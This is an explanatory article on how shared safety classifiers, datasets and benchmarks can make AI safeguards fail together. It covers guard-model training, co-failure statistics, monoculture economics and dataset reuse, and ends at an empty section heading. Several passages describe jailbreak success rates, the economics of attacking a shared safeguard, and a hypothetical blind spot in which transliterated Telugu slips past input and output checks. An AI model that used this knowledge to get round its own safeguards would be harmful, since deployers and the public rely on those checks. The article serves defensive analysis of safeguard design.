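# Shared AI safety classifiers, training datasets and benchmarks as a source of common failure

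## What AI safeguards share, and what a common-mode failure is

AI safeguards are the parts of a chatbot or other AI product that keep it from giving harmful help. These products run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a conversation. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. Many also add safety classifiers, which are separate models that label prompts or responses as harmful or harmless so that the product can block the harmful ones. A company can download a classifier published by Meta, Alibaba or OpenAI instead of building its own, train on public collections of harmful requests, and test the result on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items.

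Two products that use different language models may contain the same safeguard, and any flaw in that safeguard is then a flaw in both. When several systems fail at once from a shared cause, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Researchers disagree about how great this risk is for AI safeguards, and about whether it outweighs the benefits of tools that many people use, test and repair.

### One request through a protected chatbot

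Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot for its patients, and a user asks it how to forge a prescription for a controlled drug. An input classifier first scores the message for harmfulness, and the product blocks the message if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise the message reaches the language model, which may refuse because its developer trained it to. If the model answers, an output classifier scores the answer, and the product can still withhold it. The user gets the harmful answer only if all three checks fail. Several safeguards arranged around one model in this or a similar way are called a guardrail stack.

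Layering safeguards is called defense in depth, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) uses the phrase for the company's own combination of safety training and extra layers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a layered system at Anthropic, in which one classifier checks the input to the company's Claude model and another checks the output. The output classifier updates its score with every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces, so the system can cut an answer off midway. The team tested a version for chemical-weapons questions on jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that the team had kept out of training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers also increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage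 points and computation by 23.7%.

Checking only the prompt would take less compute, but a prompt often doesn't show whether the exchange will turn out harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared classifiers that received only the prompt with the same classifiers given both the prompt and the full response. Almost all of the best classifier's gain came from seeing the response.

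### How developers make a guard model, and how refusal training differs

A guard model is a safety classifier that developers build by fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built an early one from Meta's Llama 2, using a list of six harm categories, such as violence and hate, or criminal planning. They took opening prompts from an existing Anthropic dataset and used another Llama model to write both cooperative and refusing replies. Meta's red team, staff who attack systems to find weaknesses, then labeled each prompt and reply as safe or unsafe and assigned it a category. This produced 13,997 labeled prompts and responses, three quarters for training and the rest for evaluation.

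The trained guard receives the category list and a conversation, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word. The probability of that word is the score. The guard classifies both prompts and responses with the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), using a different instruction for each.

Alibaba's Qwen team followed similar steps on a larger scale. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes more than 1.19 million training examples and nine categories, one of which covers jailbreak attempts. Several Qwen models voted on labels for unlabeled material. Their votes matched a human-labeled sample well, but the guard would be trained on any mistake the models share. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

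That choice works like a threshold. A stricter threshold misses less harm but causes more over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two ways to set one. A balanced threshold maximizes the sum of the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items let through. A pessimistic threshold is set at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so it catches all of them. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) found that counting "controversial" as unsafe raised the share of harmful prompts that Qwen's guard caught from 47% to 84%, but lowered the share of its alarms that were correct from 89% to 69%. Two companies using the same guard can therefore see rather different behavior from it.

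In refusal training, developers train the chatbot's own language model on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals until it produces such refusals itself. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explained why OpenAI moved away from the simplest form, in which the model either complies fully or refuses outright depending on the prompt's apparent intent. This method proved brittle. OpenAI's o3 model answered one neutrally worded technical request but refused a request for the same information when the wording hinted at bad intent.

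For GPT-5, the company instead based the training on whether the answer was safe. The model first learned from examples to choose between a full answer, a limited one, and a refusal that points to alternatives. In a second stage, the reward for each answer was its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so an answer with a safety score of 0 received no reward. With either method, the safeguard is part of the chatbot's weights, so the hospital cannot separate it and lend it to a bank, as it could a guard model. Two developers can still train on the same examples, however.

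### Common-mode failure and co-failure

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with backups that fail together. A power plant keeps redundant diesel generators so that it can lose one safely, but contaminated fuel may stop them all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a common-cause failure in its risk glossary as any failure of two or more components from a single shared cause. It uses the term common-mode failure only when the components also fail in the same way. Bad fuel that keeps two generators from starting meets both definitions, while a plugged radiator that keeps one from starting and makes the other stop while running is only a common-cause failure.

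The distinction matters less for a safety classifier because it has essentially two ways to be wrong: it can pass something harmful or block something harmless. The engineering lesson about redundancy applies more directly. In a notice to reactor operators, the NRC warned that common-cause failures can be a major cause of failure in highly redundant systems, and it listed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island among its examples.

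Safeguards can also fail together without sharing any components. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses the term prompt-level co-failure for two defenses failing on the same input, whatever the cause. Some harmful behaviors are easier to draw out of a model than others, and this alone makes any two detectors fail together more often than if their errors were independent, however they work.

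An experiment with conventional software shows how strong the effect can be. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985) ran a million tests on 27 versions of one program, which programmers at two universities had written independently from the same specification. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but tests on which more than one version failed were substantially more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently, presumably because the programmers had faced the same hard passages in the specification.

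Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found the same pattern in checks on AI agents, which can take actions such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with about 1.1% if their errors had been independent. One of those judges and a set of fixed text-matching rules both missed the same action 1.3% of the time, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Yang could not establish how much of the judges' overlap came from hard cases and how much from similarity between the judges. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the measure.

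The same ambiguity arises when several guards share a blind spot, a kind of input that they reliably misjudge. Across the 14 open guard models that Harsh and colleagues tested, average detection was 78% for suicide and self-harm but 43% for threats. Common training data might explain the weakness, but so might the subtlety of threats in ordinary language. The labels could also be responsible, because most of the test items came from a dataset that the researchers labeled by applying a cut-off to automated toxicity scores. Low scores across several guards do not establish a common-mode failure without evidence of a common cause.

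### One blind spot in a hospital and a bank

Suppose a bank's chatbot runs on a different language model from the hospital's, but both companies check inputs and outputs with the same guard model. The guard handles English well but cannot interpret Telugu, a major language of India, when people type it in Latin letters. The request for a forged prescription, typed this way, passes the hospital's input check, and the answer, in the same script, passes the output check. At the bank, a request for help opening an account under someone else's name and the chatbot's answer pass the checks for the same reason. English-language tests at either company would not have revealed this weakness.

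This is common-mode failure across deployers, the organizations that put AI systems into use. Someone who discovers the gap at the hospital doesn't need to find a different one at the bank. Whether harm follows still depends on the two language models, since one may refuse a request that the other complies with. This difference gives protection unless both developers used the same refusal examples and those examples contained little Telugu.

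Two layers of the hospital's own stack have also missed the same request, which would be a problem even if the bank did not exist. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this problem with transliterated Telugu and concludes that miss rates measured in English cannot simply be multiplied to estimate the risk of an Indian deployment. Sharing across deployers means a flaw affects more of them, while each extra layer adds less protection if it shares components with the others in its stack. A bank could have this second problem even with a guard that nobody else uses, if it used that guard to check both inputs and outputs.

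Economists and computer scientists call the first situation monoculture, meaning a population of systems that depend on the same component or behave alike. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied firms that rank job applicants with one common algorithm instead of their own judgment, and showed that this can carry risks even without an unexpected shock. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examined whether such systems repeatedly fail the same individuals, and found that sharing training data appeared to make this worse. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) calls the underlying idea the component-sharing hypothesis, and it remains a hypothesis about tendencies. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised the prospect of uniform failures in systems adapted from one model, but also stressed that homogenization is "not inevitable".

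### Weights, data, benchmarks and designs

The hospital and the bank use identical classifier weights, which is the most direct kind of sharing. Open release makes this easy because anyone may download, modify and deploy models such as gpt-oss-safeguard. Identical weights give the same score to the same input under the same instructions, so the two classifiers also have the same blind spots, apart from differences in local settings.

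Training data can link safeguards that look unrelated. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced an open training set of 86,759 items that mixes synthetic prompts, real conversations and examples from human annotators. A later guard, *GLiGuard* (2026), was trained on it. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) used 10,000 requests and responses from the same set to make a language model itself avoid harmful answers. The bank could therefore buy its guard and its language model from different suppliers and still have two layers trained on the same examples. A type of request missing from those examples might then get past both, though each model's other training could fill the gap.

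A shared benchmark can leave a failure undiscovered in many products at once, though it does not cause the failure. All the benchmarks in GLiGuard's main evaluation also appear in the English evaluation of Qwen3Guard, so a kind of harm absent from them would go unmeasured in both. Developers can also use a guard model to score other models' answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers of this open language model used the WildGuard classifier to decide whether its outputs were safe and whether it had refused. If WildGuard misclassifies a certain kind of answer, the error affects the model's safety score, even if the model never runs behind WildGuard.

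Developers can reuse a defense design even when they build everything else themselves. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are trained on synthetic examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open-weight classifier of this type and notes that in such a pipeline, the detail of the category list limits what the training examples can cover. Two teams could write separate lists and generate separate data, and both classifiers could still be weak against harms that neither list covers.

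### Shared over-refusal

A common flaw can also block harmless requests in every system that shares it. The harm categories of Llama Guard 3 Vision, which *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reproduces, include "Specialized Advice", covering financial, medical and legal advice. If the hospital and the bank both applied that category strictly, their chatbots might refuse questions they were set up to answer, such as what dose of a common medicine to take or how to repay a loan.

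Operators can correct some false alarms by changing what the classifier flags. Llama Guard takes its category list as an input, so the hospital can remove or rewrite a category, and gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the operator writes. Developers can also reduce false alarms by training the classifier on harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, as HaloGuard's developers did. Missed harm is harder to correct locally, because an operator must first learn that the blind spot exists, and a forger who got an answer has no reason to report it.

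People most concerned about shared flaws want to diversify safeguards so that no single mistake affects every system. Those who favor standardization reply that a shared safeguard can be tested more rigorously, can make systems easier to compare, and can be fixed once for everyone. Others look for the cause of common failure in the models themselves, since similar training may make them fail in the same ways whichever classifiers are used with them.

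## How widely safety tools and datasets are reused

All three views assume that many AI systems share safeguards. The public evidence for this is mainly download counts and developers' accounts of how they trained their classifiers. Neither shows which products use which safeguards, so the evidence that classifiers share training data is stronger than the evidence that products share classifiers.

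### Download counts

The largest figure comes from ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), which builds open, community-governed tools for online safety. Its December 2025 *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, reports 90.5 million monthly downloads for an image classifier from the company Falconsai. The classifier was the second most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. It sorts images into "normal" and "nsfw" (not safe for work) and cannot assess text, such as a request for a forged prescription, so its popularity is weak evidence of how widely the guard models that protect chatbots are reused.

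The monthly download count has also varied widely. Middle East AI News' *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads* (2025) reported 50.8 million downloads over 28 days in February 2025. By June 2026, the page for Falconsai's *nsfw_image_detection* showed 6.2 million for the previous month, 93% below ROOST's figure. It is much more likely that a few automated systems stopped downloading the classifier repeatedly than that more than nine in ten users gave it up in six months.

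Text classifiers have lower download counts. In September 2026, Hugging Face listed about 4.5 million downloads for Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, a small jailbreak detector from 2024. In June 2026, Qwen's page for the smallest version of Qwen3Guard listed 1.3 million in a month. The software vendor Mixpeek listed 106,000 a month for *WildGuard* in July 2026. WildGuard's developer, Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), had listed 26,700 in late 2024.

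OpenAI's open classifier comes in two sizes. The page for *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* showed 59,013 monthly downloads in June 2026, and the page for the larger *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* showed 5,595 in August. The *ShieldGemma 2 model card*, for another image classifier, from Google, showed 3,346 in May. Qwen's smallest guard had more than 20 times as many monthly downloads as both OpenAI models together, but downloads don't measure how many people use a model.

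### Why downloads are a poor measure of use

Hugging Face's download figures do not show how many users a model has. *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for a particular file, usually the model's configuration file, even if the request asks only for information about the file. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* adds that the figures are not deduplicated by user. A hospital that downloads a classifier once and runs it for years adds one download, while a test system that reloads it every hour can add 720 in 30 days. Fewer than 1,900 such test systems would account for the whole monthly count of Qwen's smallest guard.

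*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and described how download counts can be too high or too low. Bots, automated pipelines and repeated requests inflate the counts, particularly for small models. Private copies, copies cached by cloud companies, and other download sites make the counts too low.

Several safety classifiers are also available outside Hugging Face. Cloudflare hosts Meta's guard, listed as *llama-guard-3-8b*, for $0.484 per million input tokens, and NVIDIA offers a newer version, *llama-guard-4-12b* (2025). Microsoft's model catalog includes the Falconsai classifier as *falconsai nsfw image detection*. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, displays a count of 864,400 for ShieldGemma, Google's text guard. A thousand companies could check their chatbots' messages through Cloudflare without raising Hugging Face's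 download count. They would also all depend on one provider's copy of the guard, and so be more closely linked than if each had downloaded its own.

Some researchers still find download counts useful. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts at most one download per user per day, leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads, and argues that this is by far the most reliable measure of adoption. *Learning From the Best* (2026), which studied what popular models have in common, found that its main results hardly changed without the most downloaded models. Lambert and Brand found that Hugging Face downloads correlated strongly with other usage data.

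Despite that correlation, downloads and usage can differ widely. Alibaba's Qwen models had by far the most downloads in Lambert and Brand's count, with 942 million by March 2026. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, DeepSeek and Xiaomi had the largest shares of open-model traffic in January 2026, at 31% and 27%. Lambert and Brand also focused on general language models, partly because small classifiers can dominate download totals, so their correlation cannot show how many products use a particular guard.

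### Where the training data comes from

Training data is easier to trace because developers often name their datasets. One of the most reused is HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless"), a set of conversations that Anthropic released in 2022. In some of them, people try to draw harmful answers out of a model. The first Llama Guard took its prompts from this dataset. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that compares guard models, lists it among the training data of Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. In each case the developer added private data, and the list does not give the proportions.

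Anthropic's prompts also reached other guards indirectly. The PKU-Alignment group at Peking University drew on them for BeaverTails, a dataset of 333,963 labeled questions and answers. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the group then trained its own guard, BeaverDam, on that dataset. *GSPR* (2025) combined BeaverTails with data from WildGuard and NVIDIA's Aegis dataset to train another guard.

Two newer collections, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, now play a similar role. WildGuardMix contains WildGuard's training and test data. Aegis 2.0 is NVIDIA's set of 34,248 prompts and exchanges, which the company has since renamed Nemotron Content Safety Dataset v2. *FlexGuard* (2026) trained a guard on both. According to *Opir* (2026), PolyGuard's developers built on WildGuardMix to produce 1.91 million training examples in 17 languages. A request from an English dataset can therefore end up in the training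 data of a guard for Italian or Hindi.

Language models wrote much of this material and many of its labels. For Aegis 2.0, people labeled whole dialogues, but a jury of language models labeled the individual responses. Open models such as Mistral 7B had written many of those responses. *GSPR* reports that 87% of WildGuard's data is synthetic. *IndicGuard* (2026) warns that its heavy reliance on text from OpenAI's GPT-4 may limit the variety of attacks it covers. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) pooled existing datasets and used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to discard examples whose labels and explanations were inconsistent. Two teams can therefore choose different datasets and still rely on closely related models to decide what counts as harmful.

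Guards can also shape refusal training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a method in which a language model generates its own safety training examples with the help of a safety classifier. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 for models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, and tried WildGuard as an alternative. If the hospital's chatbot had learned to refuse this way and also ran behind Llama Guard 3, the guard's mistakes could affect both the chatbot's own refusals and the filtering around it, even though the two products come from different companies.

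Outsiders cannot always trace a guard model's training data, even when its weights are public. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) released its weights but kept its 464,092 training examples private. The paper describes them as a mix of public safety datasets, translated material, the developers' own Russian data and synthetic attacks. In 19,398 of the examples, the developers inserted harmful requests into jailbreak templates, most of which came from publicly available testing tools. Outsiders can run the guard and study its errors, but they cannot work out how far its training data overlaps with WildGuard's.

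### Guards built on the same language model

A guard also inherits what its base model, the language model its developers fine-tuned, learned from ordinary text. The table combines *TRACE*'s list with details from the guards' developers. It includes LR-Guard, which Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained in three versions for *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*.

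| Guard | Base model | Safety training data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Llama 3.1 | Anthropic's HH-RLHF and in-house data |
| Nemotron guard (NVIDIA) | Llama 3.1 | Nemotron-Safety-Guard-Dataset-v3 |
| LR-Guard, first version | Llama 3.1 | Aegis 2.0 |
| LR-Guard, second version | Llama 3.1 | WildGuardMix |
| LR-Guard, third version | Llama 3.1 | ToxicChat |
| WildGuard (Ai2) | Mistral | WildGuardMix |
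| ShieldGemma (Google) | Gemma 2 | Anthropic's HH-RLHF and in-house data |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Qwen3 | In-house data |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Qwen3 | XGuard-Train-Open-200K and in-house data |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Llama 4 | In-house data |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | gpt-oss | In-house data |

Safety guards from different companies can share a base model. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) is built on Meta's Llama 3.1, so a company that replaced Llama Guard 3 with it would still depend on Llama 3.1. ShieldGemma has a different base model from Llama Guard 3, but the two share some training data from Anthropic. Some guards share both a base model and training data. Islam and colleagues compared the second version of LR-Guard with an earlier guard from other researchers, and both were built from Llama 3.1 and WildGuardMix. The original Aegis guard is even more closely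 related to Meta's guards, because NVIDIA made it by further training the first Llama Guard.

Guards with the same base model can still behave quite differently. Islam and colleagues tested all three versions of LR-Guard on ToxicChat, using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The version trained on ToxicChat scored 84 out of 100, while the other two scored 69 and 70. All three had the same base model and training method, so the choice of training dataset made a difference of about 14 points.

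Developers increasingly build on the same family of base models. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new fine-tuned and adapted models on Hugging Face rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. By then, Meta's share had fallen to 11% from a peak of 44%. These figures cover all adaptations, of which guards are only a small part. If guard developers follow the same trend, Qwen-based guards will often protect Qwen-based chatbots.

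### The SafetyPrompts review

Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, measured reuse across 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. They found the datasets by starting from a list of 44, asking other researchers for suggestions, and then following the references in each dataset's publication. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 (57.6%) took some or all of their content from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 (23.3%) from 2023. Of all 144 datasets, 113 (78.5%) were only in English, so a developer could easily combine several and still have no data in a language such as Telugu.

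The large rise in reuse mostly concerns tests. Researchers created 112 of the 144 datasets for evaluation and only six specifically to train models on examples of good responses. The 57.6% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often two safeguards are trained on the same examples.

Röttger and colleagues also checked which safety datasets developers used when they released a model. They took the top 50 entries in July 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and traced them to 29 releases. Developers reported results on only 14 open safety datasets for these releases. TruthfulQA was the most popular, appearing in eight releases, followed by BBQ in six. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods and BBQ tests for social bias, so neither would show whether a chatbot helps forge a prescription.

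The same survey gives equally good reason to doubt that developers had settled on common tests. Six of the 14 datasets appeared in only one release. Of the 16 releases with any safety results, 11 relied at least partly on undisclosed private data, and three of those (Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3) used only such data. The other 13 releases, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, had no safety results. Nine popular benchmark suites, which bundle many tests together, used 26 open safety datasets between them, but 17 of those datasets appeared in only one suite. Röttger and colleagues called current practice "highly idiosyncratic" and recommended more standardization.

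Newer models have replaced the ones in this survey, so its counts are out of date. Guards from 2026 such as FlexGuard and LR-Guard show that developers still reuse older data, but individual examples don't show how common reuse is overall.

### Open and closed systems

ROOST, whose founding members include Hugging Face, hopes to make open-source tools "the default foundation" for online safety. In October 2025, ROOST and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, making OpenAI the second large technology company to open up safety tools through ROOST. ROOST also started the ROOST Model Community, where people who work on online safety and developers of open models can share what they have learned. At a hackathon that December, 75 participants tested such models on their own problems, and one project examined how well gpt-oss-safeguard works when the policy or the prompt is not in English. Operators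 that use the same classifier with different policies would still share any weakness in how it reads a policy or understands a language.

ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls gpt-oss-safeguard a core component of OpenAI's own safety stack. If so, a leading closed system would rely on the same classifier as any company that downloads it. However, OpenAI describes the released models as fine-tuned versions of its open gpt-oss models. These descriptions do not establish that ChatGPT runs the same weights, and *TRACE* lists the training data only as in-house.

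The claim that everyone uses the same tools is therefore partly true for open systems. Many guards, especially those from researchers, are built from a small group of datasets and base models. The largest developers appear to be moving away from shared data. Meta used Anthropic's data for Llama Guard 3, but *TRACE* lists only in-house data for Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. In-house data can still include public prompts or labels from other companies' models, because the term describes only who assembled the data. Even a complete record of each guard's datasets and base models would not show how many hospitals or banks use it.

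There is much less evidence that closed systems reuse shared safety tools. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built their own classifiers, and neither describes using Llama Guard or WildGuard to protect its main products, so a flaw in one of those guards would not automatically affect Claude or ChatGPT. The clearest documented link runs from closed models to open safeguards. GPT-4 supplied much of WildGuard's training data, which other teams then reused, so GPT-4's mistakes about harm could have spread to guards whose developers never worked with OpenAI.

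## The case for diversity: one flaw should not reach every system

The case for varied AI safeguards rests on four premises: many systems share safeguards, systems that share a part tend to fail together, a hundred failures at once do more damage than a hundred spread over time, and developers can afford different safeguards. If all four are true, varied safeguards protect the public better than copies of one safeguard, even if the copied one is slightly more accurate.

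The evidence on reuse supports the premise about sharing mainly for open guard models. The other three need arguments of their own.

### Whether similar parts fail together

Identical classifiers make identical errors, but it is less obvious that safeguards fail together when they share only training data or a base model. *Picking on the Same Person* tested this on ordinary prediction models. It divides the share of people whom every model gets wrong by the share expected if the models' errors were independent. If two models each fail 10% of people, chance alone would make both fail the same 1%. If both actually fail the same 3%, the ratio is 3.

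In one test, the researchers trained three models on US census records to predict whether people had a job, a low income or health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or from separate random samples of equal size. Across several datasets, models trained on the same records failed the same people more often, with some exceptions. Each model's error rate was nearly identical in both arrangements, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed the difference.

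The results for shared base models were mixed. In one experiment, models judged from photographs whether a celebrity was wearing earrings or a necklace. Those built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, failed together less than models trained only on the celebrity photographs. The researchers suggested that CLIP's broader training had kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of one dataset. Shared components are therefore a reason to test two guards for common errors, but only testing can show whether the guards have them.

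### One hundred deployers

Suppose that 100 companies each run a chatbot, and that each company's safeguard has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is 1, whether the companies use separate safeguards or the same one. The variance, which measures how far the number tends to stray from that average, is very different:

- If failures are independent, the variance is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99. Five or more companies fail in only about 0.3% of years.
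- If all 100 share one safeguard, the variance is 100² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99. In 99 years out of 100 nobody fails, and in the other year everybody does.

The case for diversity depends on harm growing faster than the number of simultaneous failures. If every failure harms 50 people, an average of 50 people a year are harmed under either arrangement, and the variance gives no reason to prefer one. Faster growth is plausible for some harms. When one bank's chatbot starts helping fraudsters, the bank can switch to another product, and other banks get a warning. If every bank's chatbot did so in the same week, the banks would have no working product to switch to and would all need the same few engineers. If harm grew with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, the shared safeguard would lead to about 50 times as much harm on average.

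The objection to diversity is stronger for harms that require only one system to fail. Someone who wants instructions for making a dangerous chemical can try all 100 chatbots and needs only one to answer. The chance that at least one safeguard has failed is 63% if the chatbots use independent safeguards and 1% if they all share one. Diversity reduces the chance that every system is open to misuse, but it raises the chance that at least one is. The case for diversity is therefore stronger for fraud, where damage rises with the number of exposed companies, than for dangerous information, which can spread after a single leak.

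### What an attacker changes

The figure of 1% is based on failures happening by chance, but attackers choose where to look for flaws. Suppose it costs $10,000 to find a way past a safeguard, and each exposed company is worth $1,000 to the attacker. If 100 companies each use a different safeguard, the attacker would lose $9,000 on each one, but if they all share one, the same $10,000 brings in $100,000. A shared safeguard therefore attracts attacks that would be unprofitable against any single company's own design, so its chance of failure may be higher than 1%. If it rises to 5%, the expected number of failures rises from 1 to 5, and total harm goes up even if every failure does the same damage. This answers the objection about scattered failures better than the variance does.

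Security researchers made a similar argument about Microsoft's dominance in 2003. Alotaibi and Ahmed also trace the argument to work on combined classifiers, where an attacker who targets a property that all members share can defeat the whole group with the effort needed to defeat one. Defenders can also spread the cost of testing a shared component over all its users, so sharing doesn't automatically favor the attacker.

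Most real populations lie between 100 separate designs and 100 copies. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many distinct attacks it takes to compromise every language model in a group, rather than how often an attack on one model works on another. For eight models from five developers, the average was 5.4 attacks per harmful request. Fine-tuning the models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 lowered the average to 4.1, and further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 lowered it to 3.8. In a less varied group of six models, the same two steps lowered the average from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

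Training on a common teacher can therefore make it easier to attack a whole group of models. Tests of single models may understate this change. In a group of ten small models, the collective measure fell by 15.0% while individual robustness fell by 5.3%. The attacker had full access to the models' weights in these experiments, which did not test guard models. The search was also approximate, so the smallest sufficient number of attacks could be lower than the number found.

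### How much ten copies are worth

A standard formula converts a group of similar members into an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here N is the number of members and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would be as reliable as the average of the N correlated votes. This number falls from N when r is 0 to one when r is 1. As N grows, it approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.4 even a thousand members are equivalent to no more than 2.5 independent votes.

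*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among AI agents that bet on the answers to questions. Copies of one model had an error correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation was below 1 because each copy's output is partly random. Agents from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them counted as about 2.2. Adding copies did not improve accuracy. Markets of 5 to 40 agents were right 66% to 70% of the time, compared with 70% for a single agent. The questions came from TruthfulQA, whose focus on common falsehoods may have inflated the correlations.

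Identical copies of a guard model have a correlation of 1, so a hundred of them count as one. For the 100 deployers, the variance in the number of failures is 0.99 × (1 + 99r), where r is the correlation. The variance is 99 for identical copies, about 40 at a correlation of 0.40, and 5.9 at 0.05, which is still six times the figure for independent failures. Even small similarities greatly increase the variance in a large population, and replacing exact copies with safeguards from other suppliers removes only part of the risk.

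### When agreement misleads

Shared errors also make failures harder to notice. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) at the Gradient Institute describe "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. The institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that such a failure can look like corroboration, because every agent reaches the same wrong conclusion and none raises an alarm. If the hospital's guard clears both a prompt in transliterated Telugu and the harmful answer, the log shows two passed checks, and a reviewer may trust the result more than if there had been only one check.

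*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how misleading agreement between models can be. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine verdicts were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of similar accuracy.

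The Gradient Institute advises organizations to treat unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign. It also recommends checks that work in different ways, such as human review and fixed rules, which could catch an error that another language model would repeat.

### When a more accurate tool lowers welfare

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* uses a hiring model to show that sharing can do harm even without an attacker. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can use its own human evaluator or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor, who gives every customer the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

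If both firms buy the ranking, the firm that chooses second has to take the runner-up on a list whose errors have already affected the first firm's choice. Its own evaluator would give it a fresh judgment of the remaining candidates. The model's main theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on that list. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does best to buy the ranking, whatever the other does, even though their combined hires would be better if both used their own evaluators.

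The loss can be small, and was about 4% in one example with three candidates. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and if the vendor's list is accurate enough, it is better for everyone. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing for themselves still achieve at least half of the best possible total. Their proof assumes, roughly, that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, and without that assumption the loss can be arbitrarily large.

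Part of this model applies to safeguards. A downloaded guard is like the vendor's list, and each company has reason to pick the most accurate guard without considering what others use. But the hospital and the bank do not compete for requests. When the hospital's guard blocks a forger, the bank still has as many good options as before, so the model's reason for a loss does not apply. The model fits a stack of guardrails better, because a second layer checks what the first let through and is most useful if it checks independently.

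The proof that the loss is limited gives little reassurance about safety classifiers, because a classifier with a blind spot is wrong more often than right on certain inputs. The hiring model also includes no attacker looking for those inputs, and its human evaluators make independent errors, whereas the errors of rival classifiers trained on the same data may not be independent.

### Seven alignment techniques compared

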